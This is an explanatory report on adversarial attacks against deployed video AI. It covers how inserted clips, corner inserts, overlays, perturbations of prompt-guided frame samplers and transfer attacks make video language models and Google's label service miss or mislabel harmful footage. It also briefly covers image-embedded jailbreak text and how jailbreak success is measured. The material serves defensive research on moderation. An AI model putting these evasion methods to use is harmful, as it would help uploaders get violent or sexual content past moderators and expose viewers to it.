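# Adversarial attacks on deployed video AI: risks to content moderation and other uses, and the debate over disclosing attack research

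## What are deployed video AI systems, and what counts as an attack on one?

Video AI systems take in video and return output that a computer can search, sort or act on, such as labels, database matches or written descriptions. Online platforms use them to moderate uploads, and other businesses use them to index archives, place advertising and summarise recordings. An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to a video that makes the system return a wrong result, while viewers still see what the attacker wants them to see.

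Research on such attacks began with simpler software. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to spam filters in 2004 and the modern method to two groups that worked independently on image and other classifiers in 2013. Researchers have since extended the attacks to video, and recently to models that describe video in words. Companies can use the published research to fix their systems, but anyone else can use it to find the weaknesses, so people in the field disagree about how to disclose it.

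### Labels, fingerprints and language models

A label service runs a video through trained classifiers and returns tags. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API documentation* describes one that annotates the whole video, each segment, each shot and each frame. Google Cloud lists separate detectors for adult content, faces, logos, objects and on-screen text, among others. Customers decide how to use the tags; a trade guide from the publisher Packt suggests content recommendation, moderation, contextual advertising and searchable archives.

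Hash matching checks only whether an upload is a copy of a file that someone has already identified. The platform computes a fingerprint of the upload (the hash) and compares it with the fingerprints of known prohibited files, such as child sexual abuse material. Some fingerprints change completely when one bit of the file changes. Others, called perceptual hashes, stay nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same, so they can catch resized or re-encoded copies. Neither kind interprets the scene, so hash matching cannot identify prohibited footage that nobody has catalogued.

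A video language model takes a video and a text prompt and answers in text. According to Google, its Gemini models can describe and segment videos, extract information from them, answer questions about them and refer to particular timestamps. Such models appeal to moderation teams because they can be asked about a new kind of content in a sentence, without training a new classifier. Ordinary viewers use them too. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes people who skim a video and rely on the generated summary for its contents. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced that Google's newest version would reach the Gemini app and, within months, the "Ask YouTube" feature on YouTube's video pages.

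A platform can run all of these on the same upload, alongside user reports and human reviewers.

### One upload, from file to answer

A two-minute clip at 30 frames per second, an example from Cao and colleagues, has 3,600 frames. Processing every one would take too much memory and computing time, so the model processes only a few, selected in a step called frame sampling. Many openly available models use 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, whatever the length of the video. With 16, the samples from this clip are about eight seconds apart. Gemini's default is one frame per second, which gives 120 frames for this clip.

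Sampling frames at even intervals is simple but ignores the video's content. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, describe two alternatives. Some models sample more densely and then drop frames that look alike, while others score candidate frames for relevance to the prompt and keep the best. Google's "agentic" mode, launched in September 2026, goes further by letting the model load parts of the timeline as it works, at frame rates it adjusts to the question. Doshi and Lučić present this partly as a way to catch split-second changes, which they say are easily missed at one frame per second.

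Each sampled frame then goes to a visual encoder, a network trained on large collections of images with text. The encoder turns the frame into a grid of tokens, each a list of numbers representing one patch of the picture. A language model accepts only a limited number of tokens at once, and the frames have to share that limit with the prompt. Token compression therefore reduces the number of tokens per frame, which discards fine detail. One common design averages neighbouring tokens, shrinking a 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7, a quarter of the tokens. Commercial services also limit the tokens per frame. Google's Gemini 3 models use a default of about 1,120 tokens for a still image and 70 for a video frame. Google considers 70 enough for most description tasks and recommends 280 for dense text or small details.

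A component called the projector converts the remaining tokens into the numerical format the language model uses for words. The system joins the converted tokens and the prompt into a single sequence, which the language model uses to generate its answer.

A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let the video $V$ have $T$ frames, let $S$ be the set of $K$ frames that sampling selects, and let $q$ be the prompt. Zhu and colleagues write the answer $y$ as

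$$y = f(V_S, q), \qquad |S| = K,$$

where $V_S$ means the sampled frames only. In the example $T$ is 3,600 and $K$ is 16. The full video does not appear in the formula. Someone could replace any of the other 3,584 frames and, provided the selection stayed the same, the evidence behind the answer would be identical. The formula is a simplification for services that also process sound or transcripts, and in agentic mode $K$ is not fixed in advance. Even there, though, the answer can draw only on what the system has loaded.

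### Goals, access and constraints

Some attackers want to hide content, so that the system describes a violent clip as a harmless one. Others want the system to report something the video does not contain. If other software acts on the model's answer, an attacker may try to trigger an action, for example by placing written instructions in the picture for the model to follow. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 in which harmful instructions, drawn as text inside images, got past the safety filters of OpenAI's GPT-4V.

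Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can directly calculate which changes to the input will change the output. This is realistic for a model that anyone can download, but for a commercial service it is mostly a worst-case test. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

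A black-box attack doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals. An attacker who can query the service can work by trial and error, submitting an altered input, checking the result, and adjusting. NIST reports that recent such techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker who can't query the service has to get the video right the first time, which is harder but leaves no series of suspicious submissions for the operator to notice.

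One way to attack without queries is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the alteration on a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection, and uses the result against the target. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, and NIST cites several studies that found overlapping category boundaries in separately trained models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested both kinds of black-box access on still images, against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best success rate was 97% overall and 93% without querying the target. On those figures, blocking repeated queries would not remove the threat, at least for images.

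However, "black-box" can refer to different assumptions. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the target, does not know its sampling rate, and has only a general idea of how such models work. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows $K$, except in attacks that do not depend on which frames the model samples. That may be a small assumption for a commercial service, since Google publishes its default frame rate.

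An attack must also leave the intended content visible to a person. Anyone can defeat a moderation model by blurring a video until nothing is recognisable, but then viewers can't see the content either. Cao and colleagues therefore exclude single-frame flashes and require that the harmful material remain clearly visible to human viewers.

### Small perturbations and ordinary edits

There are two quite different ways to meet that constraint. Most of the older literature uses perturbations: small, bounded changes to pixel values, computed to alter the model's output. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered version, the attacker looks for an $x'$ that changes the answer while

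$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The left side measures the total size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is a limit small enough that people notice little or nothing. In video, the attacker may change only a few frames, which NIST calls a sparse attack, or all of them, which it calls a dense attack. The attacker must compute the change using the target's internals, queries to it, or a surrogate model.

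Other attacks need no such calculation and use ordinary edits, such as inserting a segment into a longer video or placing one picture over another. The bound above does not apply to these edits because the pixel changes are large and visible to anyone watching. The edits exploit the system's processing steps. The system may never sample the harmful frames (omission), or it may sample them but lose their content inside the model (suppression).

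The distinction matters for judging who could carry out an attack, and the little evidence available suggests that real attackers use simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, which judges pages partly by their appearance. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. This evidence is only suggestive for video, because the study covered websites and its sample contained only pages marked as uncertain. It would have missed any attack good enough to produce a confident wrong answer.

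### Why success rates do not form a ranking

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own definition of success. Comparing these rates across papers is often not a valid way to tell which attack is most dangerous, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Their examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse, but the reasoning also applies to video.

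An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how many tries count as one attempt. In a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the established method got a single response. An attack that works on 1% of tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also took the unmodified requests from another study and submitted each one 50 times to one of the safer models in that study. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

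Measured success rates also depend on the judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded, which in large studies is often another model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each, the measured failure rates can still be 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. Benchmarks can also include requests that aren't clearly forbidden. Of ten political requests labeled as forbidden in one benchmark, the team found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

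Video studies differ in the same ways. Cao and colleagues report a harmful omission rate, the share of harmful clips that go unmentioned in the model's text. Zhu and colleagues, who test defences, report a harmful detection rate, but they calculate it only over videos that have already fooled the undefended model, so the rate without a defence is zero by construction. They also count a refusal to answer as a detection, on the assumption that the harmful content triggered it. Counting refusals as misses would give a different figure. Subtracting one study's rate from 100 therefore does not give the other's. The 97% in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. Jiang and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition of robustness.

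A success rate is still good evidence that a failure occurs under the stated conditions. Comparisons within one study can be informative too, if the number of tries, the judge and the test videos stay the same.

### Missed videos and wrongly blocked ones

A moderation system can give the wrong answer by missing a harmful video (a false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive). An attacker who hides content causes a false negative, and one who plants false content can cause a false positive. Both errors also occur without an attacker, and a platform that makes its system stricter to reduce misses will generally block more harmless videos.

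The scale of uploads makes this trade-off severe. Suppose, for illustration, that one upload in 1,000 is harmful and that a system catches 95% of harmful videos while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million uploads, it misses 50 harmful videos and flags 9,990 harmless ones, more than ten for every harmful video it catches. Halving the misses by doubling the false alarms would catch 25 more harmful videos and wrongly flag another 9,990 harmless ones.

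Much of the research on hidden content measures only how often systems miss harmful videos. The harmful detection rate used by Zhu and colleagues, for instance, covers only harmful videos, so a system that flagged every upload for the prohibited content would score 100%. Before adopting a defence based on such a figure, a platform would also need to know how many harmless videos the defended system blocks.

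## Why do video language models miss harmful footage that people can see?

Harmful footage can go unreported because it never enters the model or because a later stage loses it. The main evidence for both comes from Cao and colleagues, who put violent, criminal and pornographic clips into ordinary videos and found that five open models usually answered that the videos contained no such content. Two follow-up studies tested whether better frame selection, or cleaning the sampled frames, would solve the problem. Yuxin Cao, Wei Song and Jingling Xue co-wrote all three studies, so agreement between the studies counts for less than independent replication would.

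### Three stages that can lose the evidence

Cao and colleagues trace the failures to three features that most video language models share. One is sparse frame sampling, which can skip a short segment. The gaps between sampled frames grow with the length of the video. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026), a paper on processing long videos efficiently, gives the example of a one-hour video, where even 256 frames are 14 seconds apart.

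Token compression is another reason. All the frames share one token limit with the prompt, so using more frames leaves fewer tokens for each. Averaging neighbouring tokens works much like blurring a photograph. Large shapes survive, but a small picture in a corner blends into its surroundings. Some models also compress across time. According to *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, 8 of 16 open models combine every two sampled frames into one grid of tokens. In a long video those two frames often show unrelated scenes, which the grid mixes together. Encoding the frames separately raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points on three of these models but doubled the token count. Those tests measured general video understanding, not the detection of harmful content.

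The remaining cause is the language model, which may give visual evidence too little weight and answer from patterns it learned from text. To test this, Cao and colleagues gave the same 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos in each category to one model, LLaVA-Video-7B, and to the visual encoder inside it. The two did about equally well on the harmless videos, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones. Information that the encoder had extracted was evidently not reaching the answer, but the comparison does not show where it was lost, because token compression and the projector also lie between the encoder and the answer. A tendency to answer "no" would also produce this pattern, since "no" is correct for every harmless video.

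Zhu and colleagues later separated these failures into omission, which happens when frames are sampled, and suppression, which happens inside the model. Sampling more frames can fix omission but does not help when every frame already contains harmful content. The boundary between the two is not strict, because Zhu and colleagues also count a miss as omission when the sample includes a few harmful frames among many harmless ones. Cao and colleagues' "harmful omission rate" covers both kinds of failure because it counts every miss.

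### The experiment on five open models

Cao and colleagues drew 200 ordinary videos from a public research collection and chose 10 harmful clips in each of three categories: violence, crime and pornography. For each category, they paired every video with a random clip and combined the two in one of three ways. The clip either replaced four seconds of the video at a random point, played throughout in a small window in the corner, or lay half-transparent over every frame. The team chose settings at which they judged the harmful content clearly visible to a viewer.

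They then asked each model directly whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography, and counted every "no" as a miss. Averaged over the five models, the miss rates were:

| Edit | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted clip | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Corner insert | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Frame sampling cannot explain the lower two rows, because the harmful content was in every frame. The corner results varied widely between models. For pornography, the miss rate ranged from 41% on one LLaVA model to 100% on two others. Cao and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models did better because they keep more spatial detail, which would be consistent with token compression causing the misses. Making the overlay more opaque changed the results very little on three of the five models.

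### How often would sampling alone miss a four-second clip?

For the inserted clips, sampling is a plausible explanation, and a defender can estimate how much it explains. Suppose a model takes $K$ evenly spaced frames, including the first and the last, from a video lasting $D$ seconds. The gap between frames is $g = D/(K-1)$. Ignoring the ends of the video, a segment of $d$ seconds at a random position contains at least one sampled frame with probability

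$$p \approx \min\left(1, \frac{d}{g}\right).$$

In a two-minute video, 16 evenly sampled frames are 8 seconds apart, so a four-second segment contains one of them about half the time. With 32 frames, the gap is just under four seconds, and every four-second segment contains at least one.

A simulation in the appendix by Cao and colleagues is consistent with this. They inserted segments at random into a 2,000-frame video, varying the segment length from 1% to 10% of the video and repeating each setting 10,000 times. When 16 frames were sampled, any segment shorter than 6% of the video contributed at most one. They cite this to justify using four-second clips in minute-long videos. But sampling would rarely skip such a clip entirely, because 16 frames in a one-minute video lie four seconds apart.

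The appendix also lists how each model selects frames. The table below compares the coverage expected in a two-minute video with the measured miss rate for inserted clips, averaged over the three categories.

| Model | Listed frame selection | Chance that a four-second clip is sampled | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1 per second | about 100% (four frames) | 95% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 4 to 64 frames | 10% to 100% | 100% |
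| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 4 to 64 frames | 10% to 100% | 93% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 8 or 16 frames | 23% or 50% | 97% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 16 selected key frames | about 50% if evenly spaced | 98% |

If the tests used these settings, sampling cannot account for the results. LLaVA-Video-7B would have received about four frames of nearly every clip and still missed 95% of them. For VideoLLaMA2, let $m$ be the overall miss rate and $r$ the miss rate among clips that did contribute a frame. Then

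$$m = (1-p) + p\,r.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 0.97$, $r$ is 0.94, so the model would have missed 94% of the clips for which it had a frame. Sampling 16 frames would produce a 97% miss rate on its own only if the videos lasted about 33 minutes, but the examples the paper describes in detail last 94 to 159 seconds.

ShareGPT4Video selects key frames instead of sampling at even intervals, but it also missed nearly all the harmful footage. Cao and colleagues argue from this that the main problem is the small number of frames, not how the model selects them. However, Zhu and colleagues describe the model as tiling all its sampled frames into a single image, which leaves little room for each. Its failures could therefore come from compressing the frames as easily as from sampling too few.

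Later measurements support the calculation. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports how many frames of a four-second harmful clip survived sampling in videos of about 136 seconds. For 32 evenly spaced frames, the formula predicts an average of 0.91, and the measured average over 48 videos was 0.92. Yet in a small test with 24 videos per condition, a newer model, Qwen3-VL, missed 87.5% of the clips under even sampling. Evidently, one harmful frame among 32 is often not enough for the model to detect the clip.

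In very long videos, however, frame sampling alone could produce miss rates like those in the study. If a model samples 16 frames, the chance of missing a four-second clip altogether is about 90% in a ten-minute video and 98% in an hour-long one.

### The question asked, and the models left out

The study's introduction discusses people who rely on summaries, but the experiment used a yes-or-no question that named the harm. That probably made the task easier, since a request for a summary gives the model no hint of what to look for. In the later study on sampling, Cao and colleagues found that requests for a summary often produced more misses than direct questions. The rates in the first study may therefore understate how often a summary would leave out the harm, although the study did not measure this.

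A "yes" also did not always mean that the model had detected the crime. When Cao and colleagues asked for the time, place and nature of the crime, the answers were often wrong even for videos that the model had flagged correctly. In one video of under two minutes, the theft took place at 51 seconds, but the model placed it at 59 minutes and described a woman in a hospital. An automatic filter can act on the "yes" alone, but a human reviewer sent to the wrong moment might dismiss the alert.

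Conversely, some models may simply tend to answer "no". VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video did so in at least 84% of cases for every edit and category. LLaVA-Video-7B can be checked for this tendency because the team varied the size of the corner insert over the full range. Once the insert was large enough, the model's miss rate fell below 20% in all three categories, though for crime it fluctuated at still larger sizes. This suggests that the model could generally recognise the clips when they filled enough of the picture.

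Cao and colleagues tested no closed commercial models and left out larger open models because of hardware limits. They suggest that closed models may share the flaws. They also state that Gemini 1.5 Pro samples 16 frames per video, but they cite a 2023 report on an earlier Gemini family. Google now gives one frame per second as the default for all Gemini models, so a four-second clip would contribute about four frames.

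The 16-frame figure doesn't seem to fit Gemini 1.5 either. In *VertexAI API input token count issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user cites the model's documentation, which implies that a 38-minute video should take about 588,000 tokens, or about 258 per second. Sixteen frames would need far fewer tokens in total. So the paper's example does not support extending the sampling result to Gemini. Suppression could still occur there, but only tests on the commercial models can establish how often.

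### Manipulating the choice of frames

Cao and colleagues proposed a possible remedy: selecting frames by their relevance to the prompt, which ought to work better than sampling at fixed intervals. If a moderator asks about violence, for example, the sampler selects the frames most relevant to violence. The later study tested this approach with three such samplers, six models and six categories of harm, including terrorism, scams and suicide.

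The remedy worked fairly well against simple insertion. The miss rate averaged 16.7% with the sampler that ranks frames by relevance alone, compared with roughly 90% with even sampling. Two of the three samplers typically kept more than three of the four available harmful frames, which helps explain the improvement. However, the test favoured the defence because the researchers gave each sampler a caption of the harmful clip to search for, which a real moderator would not have.

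Cao and colleagues then showed that an uploader can manipulate which frames the sampler selects. The attacker uses a public model to compute a perturbation that lowers the relevance scores of the harmful clip's frames, then adds it to the clip. The sampler ranks other frames higher and drops the harmful ones, although a person would still recognise what they show. The attacker does not need to query the target or know the moderator's prompt. Average miss rates rose to between 84% and 97% across the 18 combinations of sampler and model.

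To test whether the perturbation affected frame selection, the team compared samplers on the same 48 videos. A sampler that uses relevance scores kept an average of 1.69 harmful frames without the perturbation and 0.71 with it. A sampler that picks evenly spaced frames kept 0.92 in both cases. The harmful frames were lost because the relevance-based sampler ranked them lower, so improving the model that answers the question would not bring them back.

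The result has limits. Platforms normally re-encode uploads, and reducing the resolution to 360p cut the miss rate in one test from 94% to 46%. An attacker could try to design the perturbation to survive re-encoding, but the researchers did not test this. They also relied on their own inspection, rather than recruited viewers, to confirm that the altered clips remained recognisable. The attack does not apply to a model that processes every candidate frame. Qwen3-VL can normally take up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames, so the researchers had to replace its sampler to include it in their tests.

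Cao and colleagues excluded commercial systems because those systems' technical reports described even sampling. Google's newer agentic mode does respond to the prompt, but it works differently from the samplers in the study, so the 84% to 97% range can't be used to estimate its failure rate. An uploader might also be able to influence which frames it selects. Google recommends usually starting with agentic mode, but using the fixed-rate default when a task needs frame-level precision across the whole clip, as moderation of short uploads arguably does.

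### Why cleaning the frames did not help

In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues published the broadest test of defences so far. It covered 11 methods, designed mainly against perturbations, that all work on frames the model has already sampled. Some rebuild each frame from patterns learned from clean pictures. Others smooth or compress it, resize and pad it at random, or look for suspicious patches and remove them. One method, VideoPure, cleans all the frames together as a video.

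The team combined these defences with five models, five attacks and three categories of harm, and tested each of the 825 combinations on 100 videos. The four-second insertion and the two attacks that manipulated prompt-guided samplers aimed at omission, while the corner insert and the overlay aimed at suppression. Every model sampled 32 frames. The detection rate is the share of the undefended model's failures that a defence reversed.

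Detection rates for harmful clips were in single digits or zero for most combinations, and averaged about 4% overall. The larger LLaVA model averaged 8.2% and VideoLLaMA3 7.9%, while the other three models ranged from 0.1% to 2.4%. Pornography was easier to detect than violence or crime, probably because one frame is often enough to identify it. Detection of pornographic clips exceeded 40% in the best combinations, while detection of violence and crime rarely passed 15% under simple insertion or corner inserts.

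The choice of defence explained only 3.1% of the variation in detection rates, compared with 25.4% for the choice of model, 9.4% for the category of harm and 7.9% for the attack. The other 54.2% was residual variation, which included all interactions between these factors, so a defence can help one model with one kind of content and do nothing elsewhere. Still, a platform choosing among these 11 defences would have gained more by changing its model.

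The defences fail because simple edits contain no perturbation to remove, and in the attacks on prompt-guided sampling, the perturbation has already affected which frames are selected by the time the defence runs. Zhu and colleagues also measured how closely the sampled frames matched written descriptions of the harm before and after cleaning. No defence raised the match by more than 1.3%, and VideoPure lowered it by 21% for omission and 29% for suppression. VideoPure relies on continuous motion between neighbouring frames, which frames sampled seconds apart don't have.

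The detection rate was even lower for suppression (3.0%) than for omission (4.9%), although suppression leaves harmful content in every sampled frame. The study included only videos that had already fooled a model, so its suppression cases are ones in which the model had failed despite 32 frames of evidence. The comparison therefore does not show that suppression is the more common failure.

To test whether token compression was responsible, the team reduced it or switched it off in each model. They ran this test on the corner inserts and overlays, using the two defences that had worked best against them. Detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The larger LLaVA model's detection rate rose by 17.0 percentage points for crime and 14.8 for pornography. VideoLLaMA3's rose by 28.0 points for pornography but fell by 4.0 for violence. Detection rates for LLaVA-Video-7B and ShareGPT4Video barely changed.

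This is direct evidence that compression contributes to suppression. In a separate study of image models, *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when they produced altered images that fooled a model only after compression. Zhu and colleagues conclude that compression is what discards the harmful evidence in these cases, but 89% of the videos still went undetected without it. Some of those misses may be an artefact, since a model trained on compressed tokens may not work well without compression. If they are not, most of the loss must occur in the encoder or the language model.

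### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for omission is to sample more frames. To guarantee at least one frame from any segment of $d$ seconds, the gap between sampled frames must be no longer than $d$. The results above suggest that a model needs several frames, which requires a shorter gap. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* documentation lists 70 tokens per frame as a default for some models. At that size, a two-minute video sampled at the default one frame per second takes 8,400 tokens. Processing all 3,600 of its frames would take 252,000, as many as an hour-long video at the default rate. A platform that already has other signals of risk could reserve dense sampling for the uploads they flag.

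Random sampling makes the sampled positions harder to predict without extra computation, but it does not improve coverage by itself. If a model picks 16 moments independently at random from a two-minute video, the chance of hitting a four-second segment is about 42%, slightly lower than the 50% chance with even spacing. Starting at a random point and keeping the even spacing preserves the 50% chance. Two separate passes would raise it to about 75% but require twice the computation.

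For prompt-guided samplers, Cao and colleagues recommend varying the number of frames and checking a random sample of the discarded ones. They also suggest logging the relevance scores, so that any sudden drop is recorded. In their tests, the best of seven defences combined the scores of several models, but it reduced the attack's average success rate of 93.2% by only 15.7 percentage points. They add that an attacker who knew about this defence could target the additional models as well.

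Countering suppression requires keeping more detail in each frame, which leaves less computation for sampling more frames. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (2025) describes compression as a way to process more frames for about the same computation. *One Token per Highly Selective Frame* (2026) reduces each frame to a single token so that the model can sample more densely. That would help the model find a brief event that fills the screen, but a small insert in the corner seems much more likely to be lost. The paper was about general video understanding, not attacks.

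Giving up compression would slow the models down. *KiToke* (2026) presents a method that keeps as little as 1% of the tokens and reports that the language model then processes its input 12.5 times faster. Compression can also improve answers. *Dynamic Token Compression for Efficient Video Understanding through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned method that can outperform the uncompressed model by removing redundant tokens.

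A more promising approach may be to change which tokens the model keeps. *KiToke* favors visual patterns that are rare in the video, so it might preserve an unusual insert. However, it is designed for efficiency, and rare patterns aren't necessarily harmful. Zhu and colleagues propose methods that specifically preserve safety-relevant detail, but did not build one. Both teams also suggest giving visual evidence more weight in the language model, but neither tested this.

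Finally, a platform could run a separate image model on individual frames. Cao and colleagues expect this to catch finer detail because image models typically do not compress tokens, but they warn that the extra computation may make it impractical. The image model can also only detect harm in the frames it receives. In the study of prompt-guided sampling, adding a harm detector for the sampled frames reduced the attack's success by 8.0 points.

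Checking many frames also increases false alarms. Suppose an image model wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If it checked 120 frames from each video, it would flag about 11% of harmless two-minute videos at least once. Errors on similar frames tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower. A platform could require several flagged frames before acting, but it would then miss more of the short clips the check was meant to catch.

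## Have attacks worked against commercial services?

Researchers have fooled commercial services with altered videos and, more recently, with altered still images. The main video tests date from 2017, when Google's labeling service was new. Recent tests on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used still images, and the main study of transfer attacks on video used open models. Any claim that altered videos would fool today's closed services therefore rests partly on inference.

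### Google's label service in 2017

Google released its Cloud Video Intelligence API in 2017, with a demonstration website where anyone could try it. University of Washington researchers Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran soon tested it in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (2017). They took three sample videos from the website and inserted a still picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into each one. The picture appeared once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second.

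In all 12 combinations, the API's most confident label described the inserted picture, with confidence ranging from 89% to 99%. The remaining labels also described only the inserted picture. With the car picture inserted, the API labelled all three videos "Audi" with 98% confidence, including a video about animals that it had correctly labelled "Animal", "Wildlife" and "Zoo" before the change. Changing the labels of every shot took one inserted frame per second.

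The original video remained easy to follow because 98% of the frames still belonged to it. It is less certain whether viewers would notice the inserted frames, which each last 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second. The team's follow-up paper, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), cites research that people need about 50 milliseconds to process and understand a picture. But neither paper reports a test with viewers, and the title of another study in the reference list mentions detecting meaning at 13 milliseconds per picture.

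Follow-up tests in April 2017 showed why the attack worked. The team made a one-minute video from a single picture of a building, then replaced one frame in every second with the picture of the car. Every label described a car if the inserted frame was at one particular position within each second, and a building if it was anywhere else. The result was the same for videos of different lengths, frame rates, quality and compression formats. The API evidently labelled videos from one frame per second, always taken from the same position, so in a video with 25 frames per second, the other 24 had no influence on the labels.

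Sampling explains only part of this result. In the first tests, the picture appeared only every two seconds, so about half of the sampled frames should still have shown the original video, yet the labels described only the inserted picture. The API may have combined frames in a way that favoured a repeated picture over changing scenes, but neither paper examined this. At even lower insertion rates, the labels for some videos described both the picture and the original video.

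Less conspicuous changes also worked. The team blended the picture faintly into the sampled frames instead of replacing them, and the labels still described only the picture. Random speckle on the sampled frames was enough to produce irrelevant labels. The API also ignored sound, so adding an illegal soundtrack to a harmless video would not have changed its labels.

### Shot detection and random sampling

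The follow-up paper also reported an attack on shot detection, which divides a video into continuous camera takes. The API labeled each shot, so detection errors could, for example, prevent someone from finding an important event in surveillance footage.

The team wrote their own detector, which marked a cut wherever the distribution of grey levels changed sharply between neighbouring frames. The cuts it marked mostly matched the API's. They then softened the frames around each cut in three videos until their detector found no cuts. The API reported each video as a single shot. Slightly brightening one frame produced a false cut.

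Hosseini and colleagues proposed random sampling as a countermeasure. The API would still take one frame per second, but from an unpredictable position. If an attacker inserted one frame per second into a video with 25 frames per second, each sampled frame would have a 1 in 25 chance of being an insert. The 60 frames sampled from a one-minute video would include 2.4 inserts on average. The chance of sampling at least one insert would be about 91% ($1 - 0.96^{60} \approx 0.91$), but the original frames would heavily outnumber the inserts.

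The team could not change Google's software, so they simulated the defence by putting the inserts at random positions. Even with two inserts per second, the API returned mostly the original labels and none that described the insert. They suggest random sampling for shot detection too, at a higher rate, perhaps ten frames per second, though it would no longer find the exact moment of each cut.

The simulation shows that random sampling can stop a few planted frames from dominating the result but does not make a model more likely to sample a brief harmful segment.

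These findings date from April 2017 and do not show how the service samples frames today. Neither paper reports a response from Google or a retest of a later version. Repeating the experiment with the building and the car would show whether the service still samples frames at fixed positions. Gemini also samples one frame per second by default, but that alone does not make it vulnerable to the same attack, because a language model that receives both the original scenes and an inserted picture may well describe both.

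### How an attack reaches a hidden model

The attack on shot detection was a simple transfer attack. Videos altered to fool the team's own detector also fooled Google's because the two detectors were similar. Attacks on video language models rely on a similar resemblance between visual encoders. An encoder turns a picture into numbers called features, and encoders trained on similar pictures tend to represent them in similar ways. An attacker can therefore alter a video to disturb its features in a public model and hope that its features in a hidden model change too.

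Let $F$ be a public encoder, $x$ an original frame and $x'$ the altered version. The attacker looks for a small perturbation that makes the two sets of features as dissimilar as possible, often by minimising their cosine similarity,

$$\cos\big(F(x), F(x')\big) = \frac{F(x) \cdot F(x')}{\|F(x)\|\,\|F(x')\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. To make the model report something specific, the attacker instead maximises the similarity between the altered frame and a picture of that thing. Either way, the perturbation may rely on a quirk of $F$ that the target does not have.

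Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attribute the poor transfer of earlier video attacks between models to several weaknesses. Some attacks altered only a few frames, which the target model might not sample, and some fitted the perturbation too closely to one model's video features. Attacks designed for classifiers ignored how a language model connects pictures with words.

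Their own method uses a language model for still images as the surrogate and disturbs the output of both the encoder and the projector. It then copies each perturbation to the neighbouring frames, so the target receives altered frames whichever ones it samples.

On MSVD-QA, a collection of videos with questions about them, the attack succeeded 57.98% of the time on average, compared with 17.31% for an earlier method called FMM. The 17.31% includes one model that FMM attacked with full access to its internals. Without that model, the averages are 52% for the new attack and 14% for FMM. On a second collection, MSRVTT-QA, the new attack's average success rate is 60.76% in the results table but 58.26% in the abstract.

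The definition of success makes the earlier method look better than it was. Huang and colleagues counted a success when a model answered a question correctly for the original video and incorrectly for the altered one, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They did not subtract answers that changed from wrong to right. On the three models that FMM attacked without inside access, overall accuracy barely moved:

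| Target model | Original videos | After FMM | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 61.5% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 49.4% | 29.3% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 60.2% | 26.1% |

FMM's apparent successes on these models therefore seem to reflect unstable answers more than real damage. The new attack clearly did cause damage, lowering average accuracy across all four models in the study from 56% to 27%.

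The altered videos also made the models' written descriptions worse, although the team had computed the perturbations for question answering. On a scale from 0 to 100, the caption score fell from 62 to 38 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 52 to 4 for Video-LLaMA, the fourth model. An attack computed for one task can therefore affect another, such as summarising.

Success also depended on the surrogate. Switching from the best surrogate to another public model lowered the success rate from 75% to 57% on Video-LLaMA, but only from 46% to 43% on LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Video-LLaMA may have more in common with the best surrogate, which would explain the difference. Someone attacking a closed service cannot check which public model it most resembles.

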